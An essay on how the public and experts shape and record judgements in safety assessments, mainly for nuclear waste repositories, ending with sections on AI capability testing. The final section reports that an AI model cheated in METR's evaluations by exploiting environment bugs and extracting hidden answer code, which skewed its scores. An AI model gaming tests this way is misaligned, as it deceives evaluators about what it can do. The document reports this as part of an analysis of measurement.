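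Baron and Hershey's participants judged decisions, and nobody in either experiment read a safety assessment. The experiments therefore don't directly show that a reader who sees a low dose, or a finding that an AI model has crossed no danger threshold, will think better of the method that produced it, but the inference is plausible. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, and people in Sweden asked SKB about its high drilling doses.

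The habit is also more dangerous with safety assessments. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's survival is a fact separate from the surgeon's reasoning. In a safety assessment, however, the method itself produces the dose figure. If the method is wrong, the dose may be wrong too, so a low figure isn't evidence that the calculation is sound.

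### Trust in place of knowledge

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) link people's judgements of hazards to trust, which can substitute for knowledge they lack. Someone who trusts the regulator can accept its verdict without studying the groundwater model, which is a sensible way to save time. People rely on doctors and mechanics in the same way.

The behaviour of both the trusting German students and the distrustful Finnish opponents of disposal fits this explanation. But the groups differed in many other ways, and nobody set out to compare them. The Finns may also have lost trust because they looked at the assumptions and disliked them.

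Some of Drottz Sjöberg's experts had a similar picture of the public. One hoped that answering questions from journalists and worried individuals would help people believe that the authorities were on their side. Another said that people were less interested in technical detail than in whether experts disagreed, whether something was wrong with the assessment and what its critics said. This is only one expert's impression, but if it is right, people did care about the method and were looking for someone able to examine it for them, much as Goldman's novice does.

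### Farmers who knew the land

The clearest counter-example is Wynne's (1992) study of sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where the British government restricted the sale of sheep after fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The farmers criticised the scientists' methods, both their assumptions about the soil and the way they ran their field trials.

These farmers were non-specialists with no training in radiation science, but they knew their land and their animals. Goldman allows that a statement may be esoteric for one person but not for another. Someone who has farmed the same soil for decades may easily judge an assumption about it that a city reader could not. The farmers also stood to lose their livelihoods if the scientists were wrong.

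The case shows that some outsiders are interested in method and able to criticise it, though not every community can be expected to do the same. A resident near a repository has no experience of copper corroding over 100,000 years, but she may know a lot about where people sink wells and how much they drink from them, and assumptions about wells can change a calculated dose considerably. Local knowledge is therefore most likely to help where a model depends on the land or on how people live, as many parts of an assessment do.

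### A fair decision is another matter

Krütli and colleagues (2012) find that people care about a fair decision process when a country chooses a site for a repository. That process covers who decides, when residents can speak and whether a municipality can refuse. It is separate from the analytical method, which is how someone arrived at a dose, so the finding does not show that people care about the method. A government could choose a site fairly and still rely on a bad groundwater model.

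The Finnish debate shows the same concern. According to Andersson and colleagues, people demanded local referendums at all the candidate sites except Eurajoki, and some politicians wanted parliament to keep a strong role in later decisions. Neither demand required an opinion about modelling. Many participants, including some opponents, thought they had received enough information about the disposal plan and could influence the decisions. Evidently, people can be satisfied with their part in a decision without having examined the analysis. However, the rules of the process determine whether critics get access to the models and enough time to study them.

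### Three different remedies

Better presentation is the natural remedy for unfamiliar vocabulary and outcome bias. A report can define its terms, state the important assumptions before the result and show how the result changes when an assumption does. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who weakened outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the intentions behind a decision before they evaluated it. That gives some support for putting the reasons first, though this experiment did not involve safety assessments either. Simply warning readers to ignore the outcome would probably achieve little, since even people who think outcomes should not count are swayed by them.

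If people focus on scope because their values are at stake, explaining choices after they are made will not satisfy them. They need a say while the choices are still open. They should also have a say in choices of method that obviously affect particular people, such as whether to report the average dose or the highest one, and in assumptions about land and daily habits, which residents may be able to correct.

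Trusted intermediaries are the best solution when readers understand a statement but cannot assess it, or when a method rests on agreement within a small profession. Most people cannot judge a corrosion model, however clearly it is explained, so they need someone to judge it for them. Goldman and Levy together imply that this intermediary must be independent enough to have noticed a mistake, and must be someone the readers already trust. A regulator with a fraction of the developer's resources may not be able to find mistakes independently, and readers may not trust a well-funded panel of industry veterans.

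Outcome bias has the strongest experimental support of these explanations but is the furthest removed from safety assessments. The evidence about stakes comes from real disputes over waste, but it is thin. Trust and competence together seem to explain the most. People who can't judge a method leave it to those they trust, and start asking about it when that trust fails or when, like the farmers, they know something the experts don't.

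## Bringing outside questions into the scope before the analysis

People who want a say in which dangers an assessment covers need to have it before the analysts start work. Andersson and colleagues call discussion at this stage "front end" dialogue. They suggest beginning with what performance assessment is for, who should do it and what it should include. Outsiders can then ask about the risk criteria, the list of hazards, the rules for removing hazards from it and the choice of scenarios.

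Outsiders advise at each of these points, but the developer or the regulator decides. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority says this in its foreword to *INCLUDE* (Bergmans and Martell, 2025), a study it commissioned on how to deal with stakeholders. The authority supervises radiation safety on behalf of society and cannot delegate that duty, though it expects to make better decisions if the people concerned can influence its work.

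### From the purpose to the scenarios

A developer may want an assessment to show compliance with a limit, identify missing research or set specifications for the engineered barriers. Residents should ask which purpose it serves, because a study meant to find gaps in the research can easily be mistaken for a verdict on the site. The developer usually chooses the purpose, within the regulations, and should state it and the main assumptions at the start of the report. Wilmot and Galson suggest that a facilitator could also question the people making these early judgements and record their reasons, as in an elicitation.

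Risk criteria define how safe is safe enough, and the regulator normally sets them. The people affected may want to know whom a limit protects, for how long, and whether it applies to a dose or to a risk. The choice between dose and risk can decide whether a repository passes. Under invented limits of 1 millisievert for the dose from any single event and 0.1 millisieverts for the expected dose, the unlikely 100-millisievert event described earlier would break the first but easily meet the second, because it adds only 0.01 millisieverts to the expected dose. The record here is the regulation itself, preferably published with the comments the regulator received and its replies.

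The developer's analysts compile the list of features, events and processes, and they may have left something out. Wilmot and Galson want the list to stay open to additions from stakeholders. They recommend documenting it clearly, possibly in an electronic database, so that a reviewer can trace each item. It would also help to record who proposed each item, since that person will want to know what happened to it.

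Outsiders might care about the rules for screening the list because small annual chances add up over a long assessment period. Suppose analysts may drop any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in a given year. Over a million years, an event just below that cut-off has about a 1 per cent chance of happening. If the analysts drop ten such independent events, the chance that at least one of them happens is nearly 10 per cent. Where regulations don't fix the cut-off, Wilmot and Galson think the regulator, developer and stakeholders could discuss what would be acceptable to all of them. The analysts should record the rule and, for each item they reject, why they think the rule applies.

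Wilmot and Galson say that there is no absolute criterion for deciding whether the regulator or the developer should choose the scenarios. American regulations, for example, required an analysis of the repository both undisturbed and disturbed by human intrusion. Developers also choose scenarios for being easy to understand, easy to compute or comparable with those for other sites.

Stakeholders can ask whether the scenarios include the events that worry them, and whether the results will count towards the risk total. The Environment Agency for England and Wales took the preliminary view that highly uncertain events belonged in supporting calculations, and that dialogue was the best way to decide how extensive those calculations should be. SKB similarly left its drilling scenario out of the risk total. Whoever chooses the scenarios should describe them clearly before anyone runs the calculations.

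### What the specialists keep

Wilmot and Galson rely on quality assurance rather than dialogue for computer code. Quality assurance is the routine checking and record-keeping that staff carry out throughout a project. Programmers document how they specified, designed and tested the code, and keep a history of its versions. This is reasonable because no resident could sit in on every decision about a program, and good records at least allow a reviewer to examine those decisions later.

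This division of labour excludes outsiders from part of the screening, as well as from decisions about models and parameters. They may help write the screening rules, but the analysts apply them, with documentation and peer review as safeguards. A resident might therefore agree that analysts can ignore sufficiently unlikely earthquakes, but have no say in whether a particular earthquake is unlikely enough.

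When developers and regulators discuss the risk criteria, they can bring forward some of the choices that residents have a stake in, such as averaging doses or assuming a particular diet. This would be much harder for a simplification that a programmer makes halfway through the project, because nobody knows about it in advance.

### Why dialogue has to start early

Wilmot and Galson write that dialogue, like quality assurance, "cannot be 'added later'" if it is to work. They think dialogue is no longer an effective way to examine the judgements in an assessment once the developer has submitted it with a licence application. By then, stakeholders would face a fait accompli, and the developer would have spent years building on the original scope and would have good reason to defend it.

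This reflects a change in how experts understand their own results. In the traditional view, judgements were substitutes for further analysis, and the results would approach a "true" answer as more information came in, so the public needed only a good explanation. Wilmot and Galson treat the results as illustrations and argue that social and political issues also influence the decision. If they are right, stakeholders have something to contribute before the experts reach an answer.

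Their main example is Canadian. In 1998 an environmental assessment panel reviewing a disposal concept from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited called for a public review of whether the risk criterion was acceptable, or whether a rule based on dose would make decisions more explicit and visible. Wilmot and Galson think an assessment cannot credibly continue without consensus on such a basic judgement. But the panel raised the question after the company had submitted its assessment. Such questions can be asked this late, though the answers may undermine completed work.

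Early dialogue doesn't remove the need for later dialogue. Bergmans and Martell interviewed Swedish stakeholder groups about how the regulator should deal with them after the government had approved the repositories. Stakeholders wanted open discussion in addition to the usual requests for written comments. Bergmans and Martell warn that as regulators concentrate on technical detail, people may lose opportunities to discuss wider concerns.

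### Swedish municipalities and the radiation guidelines

Sweden tried involving people at the risk-criteria stage. In 1998 the Swedish Radiation Protection Authority (SSI), which later became part of the present regulator, issued regulations on the final disposal of nuclear waste. It then began writing general guidelines to accompany them and consulted Oskarshamn and Östhammar, the two municipalities where SKB was investigating sites. Andersson and colleagues considered this a good place to begin because the regulations determine which questions a developer's assessment must answer.

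SSI held a seminar on the criteria in August 2002 and commissioned four focus groups that October, two in each municipality. Drottz-Sjöberg led the discussions, with an SSI expert present to answer questions (*Focusing on SSI's risk and radiation protection criteria*, 2003). Each group had 8 to 12 people and met for about two and a half hours. Participants included local politicians and officials, members of safety committees, and people who owned land or property in the investigation areas. They signed up through the municipal executive, so most were residents who already took an interest.

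Many participants objected to the scope. SSI was writing guidelines for the period after the repository is sealed, but they thought the years before sealing raised more immediate questions. They asked about transport, the ventilation of the open repository, accidents during perhaps 30 years of filling it, and terrorist attacks. They also wanted to know whether keeping the waste retrievable would make the repository less safe, and asked SSI to produce worst-case scenarios.

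The risk criterion puzzled participants. One wondered what a one-in-a-million risk of injury meant, given that some people do win a Volvo at bingo. Others asked what "optimisation" was meant to optimise, and whether SKB might accept less safety to save money when choosing the thickness of the canisters.

Comments differed on which period mattered most, with one favouring the first 5,000 years and another the 100,000-year perspective. A guideline that chose a single period of concern could not satisfy both. Andersson and colleagues accept that consensus on such matters is not always possible or even desirable, which is more realistic than Wilmot and Galson's hope of settling the key judgements first. They propose that the assessment should cover the competing values and show how much the choice between them affects the decision. This could be as simple as reporting the results for both periods,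 but for retrievability it might mean assessing two designs, and Andersson and colleagues question whether the available tools are mature enough.

The authority had invited the participants to discuss criteria, but some also asked a good deal about method, including the modelling. They wanted to know how anyone could tell that complex calculations were correct, which assumptions SKB had made, and which uncertainties SSI left out when it checked compliance. One suggestion was to show a mathematical model with all its parameters and follow it through to the final figure. Wilmot and Galson leave these subjects to peer review and quality assurance.

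Drottz-Sjöberg took notes, sorted the questions by subject and arranged for the participants to comment on a draft of her report. She left out the answers that SSI's experts gave during the meetings. An expert group at SSI was to reply to the municipalities separately, probably during 2003. Her report is a fairly good record of what people asked, although she acknowledges that another author could have grouped the questions differently.

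Öhlén (2006), in *Utgångspunkter för SSI:s granskning av ansökan för en inkapslingsanläggning och ett slutförvar*, later listed SSI's regulations and general guidelines among the starting points for SSI's review of SKB's licence applications. So the municipalities had asked the right people at a useful time. But Drottz-Sjöberg finished her report before SSI had replied, so it doesn't show whether the questions changed the guidelines.

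### A British dialogue on reactor designs

British regulators consulted the public about generic design assessment, in which they can examine the safety, security and environmental effects of a reactor design before a company applies to build it at a particular site. The Environment Agency led a public dialogue about these assessments and reviews the project in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Communication on the Safety Case for a Deep Geological Repository* (2017).

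The regulators began with an online survey, which drew 400 responses. They then held workshops of about 20 people each near Oldbury in England and in Bangor in Wales, close to where a company proposed to build a Japanese-designed reactor. Some participants returned for a third workshop to discuss the issues in more depth. Regulators gave talks on nuclear fission, the reactor, radioactive waste and their own role. Participants questioned them, worked in small groups and criticised the regulators' websites and consultation documents.

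The survey respondents' main concerns were safety (81.5 per cent), radioactive waste (78.3 per cent) and the effects of radioactive discharges on people and the environment (75.6 per cent). At the workshops, people asked for simpler language and a clearer explanation of how the assessment fitted into the process of building a power station. They preferred to meet regulators face to face. They also wanted to know how a reactor would affect their own area, which a generic assessment leaves until later. The word "generic" made the assessment sound as if it had nothing to do with them.

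After the first two workshops, the regulators sent all participants a document answering their questions. When the Environment Agency wrote its review, the regulators were still considering talking to communities near the proposed sites before a formal consultation in 2016, and producing graphics to explain the process.

The project is therefore only partly an example of public input into scope. The regulators wanted to know how to inform people, involve them and earn their trust. They did not ask participants to propose hazards or reconsider the safety criteria, and the assessment of the reactor had already begun. Participants' trust and knowledge rose noticeably during the first workshops, but the evidence for this includes marks they made on a flipchart at the beginning and end of the day. People may have good reason to trust a regulator more after meeting its staff, but that doesn't mean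 they have influenced what it assesses.

### Time, fatigue and scientific standards

Front-end dialogue takes time and money, as the British participants acknowledged when they asked for more face-to-face meetings. However, the British regulators assess designs early because they can influence them most efficiently then and save developers expensive delays. The same reasoning applies to scope. Adding an event to the list at the start costs much less than discovering, after years of modelling, that it should have been included. The consultation can also be small. The four Swedish groups took up between 80 and 120 hours of participants' time in discussion, which is very little for a project that lasts decades.

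Consultation fatigue is harder to deal with. In its account of the 2005 consultations, SKB was concerned that most inhabitants of the two municipalities had been following its work for more than a decade, and thought it would need to renew its working methods to keep their interest. The Environment Agency also concluded, from its review of a low-level waste repository in Cumbria, that communicating too often over a long period could tire people. As people drop out, those who remain may become less representative of their neighbours.

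More meetings would probably make this worse. Organisers should concentrate on the few choices still open and tell people what their contribution could change. The British participants asked for this. People who are told before a meeting that a decision is final are less likely to feel cheated than people who find out afterwards.

Andersson and colleagues take seriously the fear some scientists may have that public involvement will weaken the analysis, because a performance assessment is useful only if it follows scientific and engineering standards. They propose that stakeholders help set the framework, for instance by suggesting scenarios, while specialists remain responsible for the analysis. A resident could ask what an earthquake would do to the repository, and specialists would work out how far the rock would move. Andersson and colleagues also point out that if experts control the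 whole assessment, they can be accused of making it self-fulfilling.

This answer works well when people want to add questions but less well when they want to remove them. A municipality that hopes for jobs, or a developer that hopes for a licence, could press for screening rules that exclude an awkward event. The safest arrangement would let anyone propose an addition but require a written technical or regulatory reason for every deletion. Analysts would still have to examine some unlikely events, but the screening rules would limit the extra work.

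### When someone raises a new scenario

Even a well-run consultation will miss something. When a person raises a scenario that nobody has considered, the analysts should assess it. They don't have to run a full calculation each time. They can first check whether an existing scenario covers the event under another name. If none does, they should add it to the list and screen it by the same rules as the others. They should tell the person who raised it what they decided and why, including any dose they calculated.

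One of the Swedish participants asked what would happen to the radiation dose if people changed what they consumed. To answer, an analyst could change the diet in the model and send back the new dose. The question about terrorist attacks before the repository was sealed would need a different reply, because it fell outside the guidelines SSI was writing. SSI could explain why, but it should also say who was responsible for the problem. Otherwise, each organisation might assume another was dealing with it.

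The Environment Agency did something similar in Cumbria, where it addressed every consultation comment in its published decision document. Publishing the replies lets others see that someone has already asked their question, and object if the answer is poor. The rule should also apply after the developer has submitted its case, but by then a serious new scenario could mean reopening the models as well as the list.

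## Finding and recording the judgements

An agreed list of hazards and scenarios settles what the analysts will study, but they still make many choices while studying it. Outsiders seldom see these choices, and the analysts may not notice some of them. One remedy is an assumption register, which lists each important judgement with its owner, the reason for it, the alternatives and any disagreement. Writing an entry is fairly easy when somebody remembers making the judgement, but finding the other judgements takes more effort.

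### Individual, group and elicited judgements

Wilmot and Galson classify expert judgements by how people make them, because this largely determines how easily a reviewer can trace them. One person makes an individual judgement, usually as part of their daily work. If a colleague asked for it, there is probably a memo or a report. Otherwise the only record may be a line in a notebook, and some individual judgements leave no record at all. This can happen when a beginner doesn't realise that they are making an important choice, or when an experienced person knows the subject so well that they no longer see a choice.

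A group judgement is a decision that several people record and accept joint responsibility for. If colleagues discuss a problem and one of them later decides what to do, that is an individual judgement. Minutes make group judgements easier to trace, but tracing them can be difficult if the group met only to solve one problem and then disbanded.

Elicited judgements are the easiest to trace. Someone has to recognise that the project needs a judgement, and define it precisely, before spending money on a panel of experts, so the record starts before the judgement is made. Judgements can also be explicit without elicitation, since an engineer can explain a choice in a memo. An earlier classification by Bonano and colleagues (1990), which Wilmot and Galson mention, is therefore too crude, because it counts elicited judgements as explicit and all others as implicit. Elicitation can also hide judgements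 made in the process itself. When four teams of experts considered future societies for an American repository, some of the differences between their answers came from the different approaches of the people questioning them.

### Why code is harder to trace than data

Developers document parameter values better than the assumptions built into the code, partly because a model can't run until someone enters every value, but it can run without anyone stating its assumptions. A programmer who treats the rock as uniform writes equations for uniform rock, and nothing in the finished program shows that cracks were left out. Other people often get their first chance to question this when they read the written report on the code, and by then the programmer may have forgotten that there was a choice. Teams probably do better than individuals because they have to discuss a design before they can divide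 the work.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, worked with Wilmot and Galson's firm on a database that would include a blank of this kind for every judgement. It would record each activity in an assessment, such as an experiment or a calculation, as a "transaction". If a transaction involved a judgement, staff would have to complete a field about it before anyone could use the output elsewhere. This is a good idea, but somebody still has to notice that a transaction involves a judgement, and a person in a hurry can complete the field without writing anything useful. Wilmot and Galson accept that such a system needs the same commitment to recording reasons as any other.

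### Listing assumptions and finding the unstated ones

*A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) describes a procedure for finding and ranking assumptions, and tests it on the Dutch Environmental Outlook, an official assessment of how the environment might change over several decades. The institute that produced the Outlook had faced a scandal in 1999, when an employee accused it of deceiving the public with studies based on poorly validated models and few measurements.

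The test covered two figures in the Outlook of 2000: the change in the length of the growing season, and the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone. A later journal article, *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* (2011), uses the ozone case as its example.

Ideally, analysts list their assumptions as they work. If they haven't, someone can work back from the final figure, using documents and interviews to reconstruct the calculations. The researchers did this, then asked experts at a workshop to check and complete the lists, which came to 23 assumptions for the growing season and 24 for ozone.

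This finds assumptions that somebody wrote down or remembers. To find the rest, Kloprogge and colleagues recommend asking what else each stated assumption implies. For example, anyone who uses the concentration of ozone in the air as a measure of people's exposure is also assuming something about how much time those people spend indoors. It also helps to check where one model feeds into another. PBL's *Goals and use*, the Dutch environmental agency's guide to the method, lists these links as a common source of assumptions, because one model's output often has the wrong scale or level of detail for the next.

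People from outside the team are useful here, since every analyst has blind spots. A regulator can also ask a separate panel to make an important judgement afresh. Wilmot and Galson think that if the panel arrives at similar values and assumptions, this gives some assurance that the developer's implicit judgements are reasonable. If it doesn't, the two groups can look for the assumption they disagree on. But this is expensive, and a panel that already knows the developer's answer may drift towards it.

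A team that finds an implicit assumption has to do more than write it down. Kloprogge and colleagues divide a choice into four phases, in which an analyst notices that there is a choice, lists the options, picks one and checks it. An analyst who didn't notice the choice won't have listed the options, so the team has to list them for the first time, perhaps years later. Until it does, the accurate entry under "alternatives" is that nobody considered any.

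No team can record every judgement. Strigini (2004) points out in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases* that people use judgement even to accept a simple step of arithmetic, so a team that tried to argue every step explicitly would never finish. He thinks experts should argue the hard points explicitly and leave only the easy ones to unaided judgement, but in his experience people tend to invoke "expert judgement" for the hard ones.

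### Ranking by effect and by weakness

An assumption deserves attention if it strongly affects the result and has a weak basis. Analysts can measure the effect by changing the assumption and repeating the calculation. SKB's assumption about the silver in a broken canister would rank high because it changes the dose rate about thirtyfold. Repeating the calculation is often impractical, because a different assumption may require a new model. Experts then have to estimate the effect, preferably after discussing it.

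For the strength of the basis, Kloprogge and colleagues started from the work of Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), who proposed giving numbers a "pedigree". Experts score how people produced a number, and how well other specialists accept it, on a scale from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). Their scale for research results has four criteria:

| Criterion | 4 (strong) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
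| Theory behind the number | Established theory | Model based on theory | Computer model | Statistical processing | Definitions only |
| Data input | Review | Historical or field data | Extrapolation | Calculation | An expert's guess |
| Peer acceptance | Total | High | Medium | Low | None |
| Agreement among colleagues | Everyone except cranks | Everyone except rebels | Rival schools | Field still in its infancy | No opinion |

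SKB's assumption that nobody will drill into the repository for 300 years would score low for data input, because there are no field data on the next three centuries. It might score higher for peer acceptance, since other studies use periods of the same order.

Kloprogge and colleagues changed the criteria to suit assumptions. Theirs are:

- whether a shortage of time, money or data forced the choice
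- how plausible the assumption is
- how many alternatives there were
- whether other analysts would have made the same assumption
- whether stakeholders would have made it
- how far the choice might reflect the analyst's own views and interests

They scored each from 0 to 2, where 0 leaves the most room for personal values and preferences. They stress that this measures only the room for such influences, because nobody can reconstruct an analyst's real reasons for a choice. A separate score rates the effect on the result, with 0 for the strongest. They later recommended a finer scale, and PBL's version runs from 0 to 4.

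Five experts scored 14 ozone assumptions. The weakest link concerned the relative risk, which is how much ozone raises a person's chance of dying or going to hospital. The Outlook's analysts had assumed that it was the only source of uncertainty in the step from ozone concentrations to health effects. This assumption averaged 0.7 on the six criteria and 0.2 for its effect. All five experts gave it 0 for plausibility, the score for a "fictive or speculative" assumption, and thought there were ample alternatives. Yet they gave it 1.4 for agreement among analysts, so they expected a fair number of their colleagues to have assumed the same thing. Drottz Sjöberg's worry about experts who agree on something wrong seems justified here.

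Scoring the basis and the effect separately can change which assumptions look important. When the participants first ranked the assumptions, they placed constant global background ozone levels ninth. After they scored it, this assumption was among the four weakest links.

However, averaging the six criteria can also hide a problem. The Outlook's analysts assumed that changes in the mix of air pollutants would not alter the relative risk from ozone. All five experts gave this assumption 0 for plausibility, and they judged its effect on the result to be as strong as that of the weakest link. But its average was 1.4, too high to count as a weak link, because the experts saw hardly any alternatives and thought other analysts would have done the same. A reader would surely want to know that the result depends heavily on an assumption the experts found speculative, even if there was no better one.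 A register should keep the separate scores and highlight any 0 for plausibility. PBL's coloured diagrams help, because they show each criterion separately and mark disagreement in amber.

The scores are also judgements, and the procedure affects them. The growing-season group agreed on seven key assumptions and stopped, while the ozone group kept every assumption that any member had chosen and so had twice as many. Participants found it hard to say whether stakeholders would agree with an assumption, partly because the answer depended on which stakeholders they had in mind. Inviting some stakeholders would help, although they may be unable to score very technical assumptions. Kloprogge and colleagues report a suggestion from another workshop that stakeholders could choose a trusted expert to take part for them. Pedigree scores are a sensible way to decide what to examine more closely, but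 small differences between them mean little.

### What to write down

Each entry needs an owner who can answer questions about the judgement and has the authority to change it. The owner may not be the person who made the judgement, since that person may have left. The entry should give the real reason for the judgement, even if it is only that the team ran out of time. It should also list the alternatives and, where known, the result each would have given.

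Dissent is the easiest part to lose. Wilmot and Galson recommend as a model the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on peer review, which lets reviewers who disagree with the group's findings add individual statements to its report. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, give a good reason to do the same in a register. The most confident person is usually a good guide on questions that most people get right, but the least confident person is more likely to be right on questions that most people get wrong. A team cannot tell in advance which kind of question it faces, so if it records only the majority view, it may discard the correct answer.

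Analysts should write the entry when they make the judgement. Kloprogge and colleagues found that their method could be used on a finished assessment, but by then it is too late to change the assumptions or add to the published report. A complete register will be too long for most reports, so it needs to be a separate document, with a reference from each result to the entries it depends on.

### Elicitation, step by step

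If a judgement has a strong effect and a weak basis, it may be worth an elicitation. In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke describe the method used at Delft University of Technology on subjects from flange leaks to volcanoes. Their studies involved 4 to 20 experts. Each expert spent between a few hours and a week on the estimates, and a whole study took between one month and one year of working time. Wilmot and Galson report that three specialists are often a good compromise between cost and breadth of knowledge.

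The project team begins by writing down the procedure and the exact question, including the form of the answer. "How safe is the seal?" is too vague, because two experts could interpret it differently. The team should also decide how to combine the answers before it sees any. Goossens and Cooke hope that the parties to a dispute will agree to the method in advance. Anyone who later rejects the result would then have to explain what was wrong with the method.

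Next, the team chooses experts who represent the main schools of thought. An independent committee can rank the candidates, which makes the choice more credible. The team tests the questions and trains the experts, many of whom have never expressed their beliefs as probabilities. In the elicitations for the American repository, the experts received training at a first meeting, then studied the question, and gave their answers at a second meeting.

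A facilitator with a background in probability leads the session. An analyst who knows the subject may help, and another person takes notes. The facilitator asks how the expert has broken the problem down, then asks for numbers and the reasons behind them. Asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. Strigini adds that people are much better at judging probabilities when they can count events, so it is probably better to ask "How many seals out of 100 would leak?" than "What is the probability of a leak?"

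The facilitator also asks about the same quantity in several ways. An expert might first name a value that the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall below, then divide each half in the same way. The facilitator can then ask how likely the figure is to lie within a certain range. If the two answers conflict, the facilitator and the expert discuss the difference, and the expert revises one answer.

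Afterwards the project team, not the experts, should put the parts of the problem back together, because the experts could adjust one part to get the overall answer they wanted. The team then combines the experts' answers, tests how robust the combination is and lets the experts review the outcome. Goossens and Cooke want the record to include the experts' names, their individual estimates and the tools used to process them, so that a competent reviewer could reproduce the result.

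The Delft method also tests the experts with "seed questions", to which the organisers know the answers and the experts don't. Suppose a team needs to know how spread out a cloud of poisonous gas would be 50 kilometres from a leak. Measuring that is impractical, but researchers can measure the spread at 1 kilometre and ask the experts to estimate it. Experts who do better on such questions have more influence on the combined answer.

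### When expert estimates are reliable

Seed questions test calibration as well as knowledge. An expert who gives ranges with 90 per cent confidence is well calibrated if the true value falls inside them 90 per cent of the time. Rae and Alexander describe a dispute over whether this is a fair test. Bolger and Rowe object that someone may do well on the seed questions through skill with probabilities and still know little about the main question. Cooke replies that his weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why it should not carry over to the main question. The dispute was still going on 25 years after he introduced the method.

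Rae and Alexander searched several disciplines for evidence on when expert estimates of accident risk deserve special weight. They conclude that experts plausibly have an advantage where they understand the specific causes. This advantage is greatest when a problem involves a few physical laws from one field. Experts can predict how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect the temperature much better than they can predict how governments will respond. For a repository, an engineer's estimate of how heat spreads from a canister should therefore carry more weight than their estimate of how often people will drill.

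Experience is much less valuable without feedback. In one experiment, insurance underwriters estimated death rates, which they saw regularly at work, and did only slightly better than lay people. Experts lose this small advantage when nobody knows the answer until later, yet they still tend to give narrower ranges than lay people. Major accidents are so rare that the people estimating them may never learn whether they were right. Some safety standards set failure rates so low that no test could demonstrate them. Rae and Alexander think an expert who vouches for such a rate is really endorsing the design and the way the company produced it. If so, the register should record this, because a reader will otherwise mistake the figure for a measurement.

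Training with feedback can correct a tendency to guess too high or too low, although most of the research concerns questions that don't involve forecasting. The evidence on breaking problems into parts is mixed. Breaking them up lets specialists answer the parts they know best, but the breakdown may be wrong.

A simple average of several experts' estimates is usually better than one expert's estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a part fails 4 per cent of the time and two experts estimate 2 and 8 per cent. They are wrong by 2 and 4 percentage points, or 3 on average, but the average of their estimates is 5 per cent, which is wrong by only 1. If they had estimated 6 and 8 per cent, their average of 7 would be wrong by 3, no better than picking one at random would be on average. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but doesn't remove a bias the experts share. Rae and Alexander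 found no evidence that fuzzy algorithms, neural networks or other complicated processing does any better.

Strigini advises trusting a particular expert's judgement only if there is an explicit argument for doing so. The expert should have relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. He doubts that many safety cases could supply such an argument. He also warns that estimates influence decisions even when people know the estimates are untrustworthy, so labelling a number "uncertain" offers little protection.

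### An invented example: no successes in 60 trials

Suppose a company tests whether its AI model will help an untrained user with a dangerous task, and all 60 of its testers' attempts fail. The company could report a success rate of zero, but a model with a small chance of helping might easily have produced the same result.

If the true chance of success in each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent:

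(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.0487, or about 4.9 per cent.

That is the bound for one attempt, but a real user can try again. If a user makes ten independent attempts, the bound on at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0487)^10 ≈ 0.39, or about 39 per cent.

This doesn't mean that the company should expect 39 per cent of users to succeed. It means that 60 failures are not enough to rule out a rate that high. Both figures come from the same tests, and the difference between them is a judgement about how people will use the model. The register might hold this entry for it:

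| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim it supports | An untrained user is unlikely to complete the task with the model's help |
| Judgement | A persistent user makes ten attempts, each independent and no more likely to succeed than a test trial |
| Owner | Head of testing |
| Reason | Nobody in a small pilot study made more than ten attempts |
| Evidence | 60 trials without a success |
| Effect on the result | Upper bound of 39%, compared with 4.9% for one attempt and 99% for 100 attempts |
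| Alternatives | Report the figure for one attempt; assume 100 attempts; test repeated attempts directly |
| Strength of basis (0 to 2) | Plausibility 1; number of alternatives 0; agreement among analysts 1 |
| Dissent | One tester expects users to learn from their failures, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed |
| When to review | If usage records show that people often make more than ten attempts |

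The dissenting tester's objection is reasonable, because learning could push the true figure above 39 per cent. But if the model refuses a particular user every time for the same reason, ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. The company could avoid the argument by giving 60 testers ten attempts each. If they all failed, the upper bound on a user's chance of succeeding within ten attempts would be 4.9 per cent, and the company would not have to assume that one person's attempts are independent. This would take 600 attempts instead of 60, which may be why the company assumed independence.

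Scoring also needs an entry. Suppose that in one trial the model gave instructions that were complete except for a single step. The bounds stay at 4.9 and 39 per cent if the company counts this as a failure, but rise to about 7.7 and 55 per cent if it counts it as a success.

### One AI model, three time horizons

A scoring rule had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It is easy to mistake this for the time a model can keep working.

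GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

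Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the rival company Anthropic. The highest is about 24 times as long. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success seems too generous, and counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

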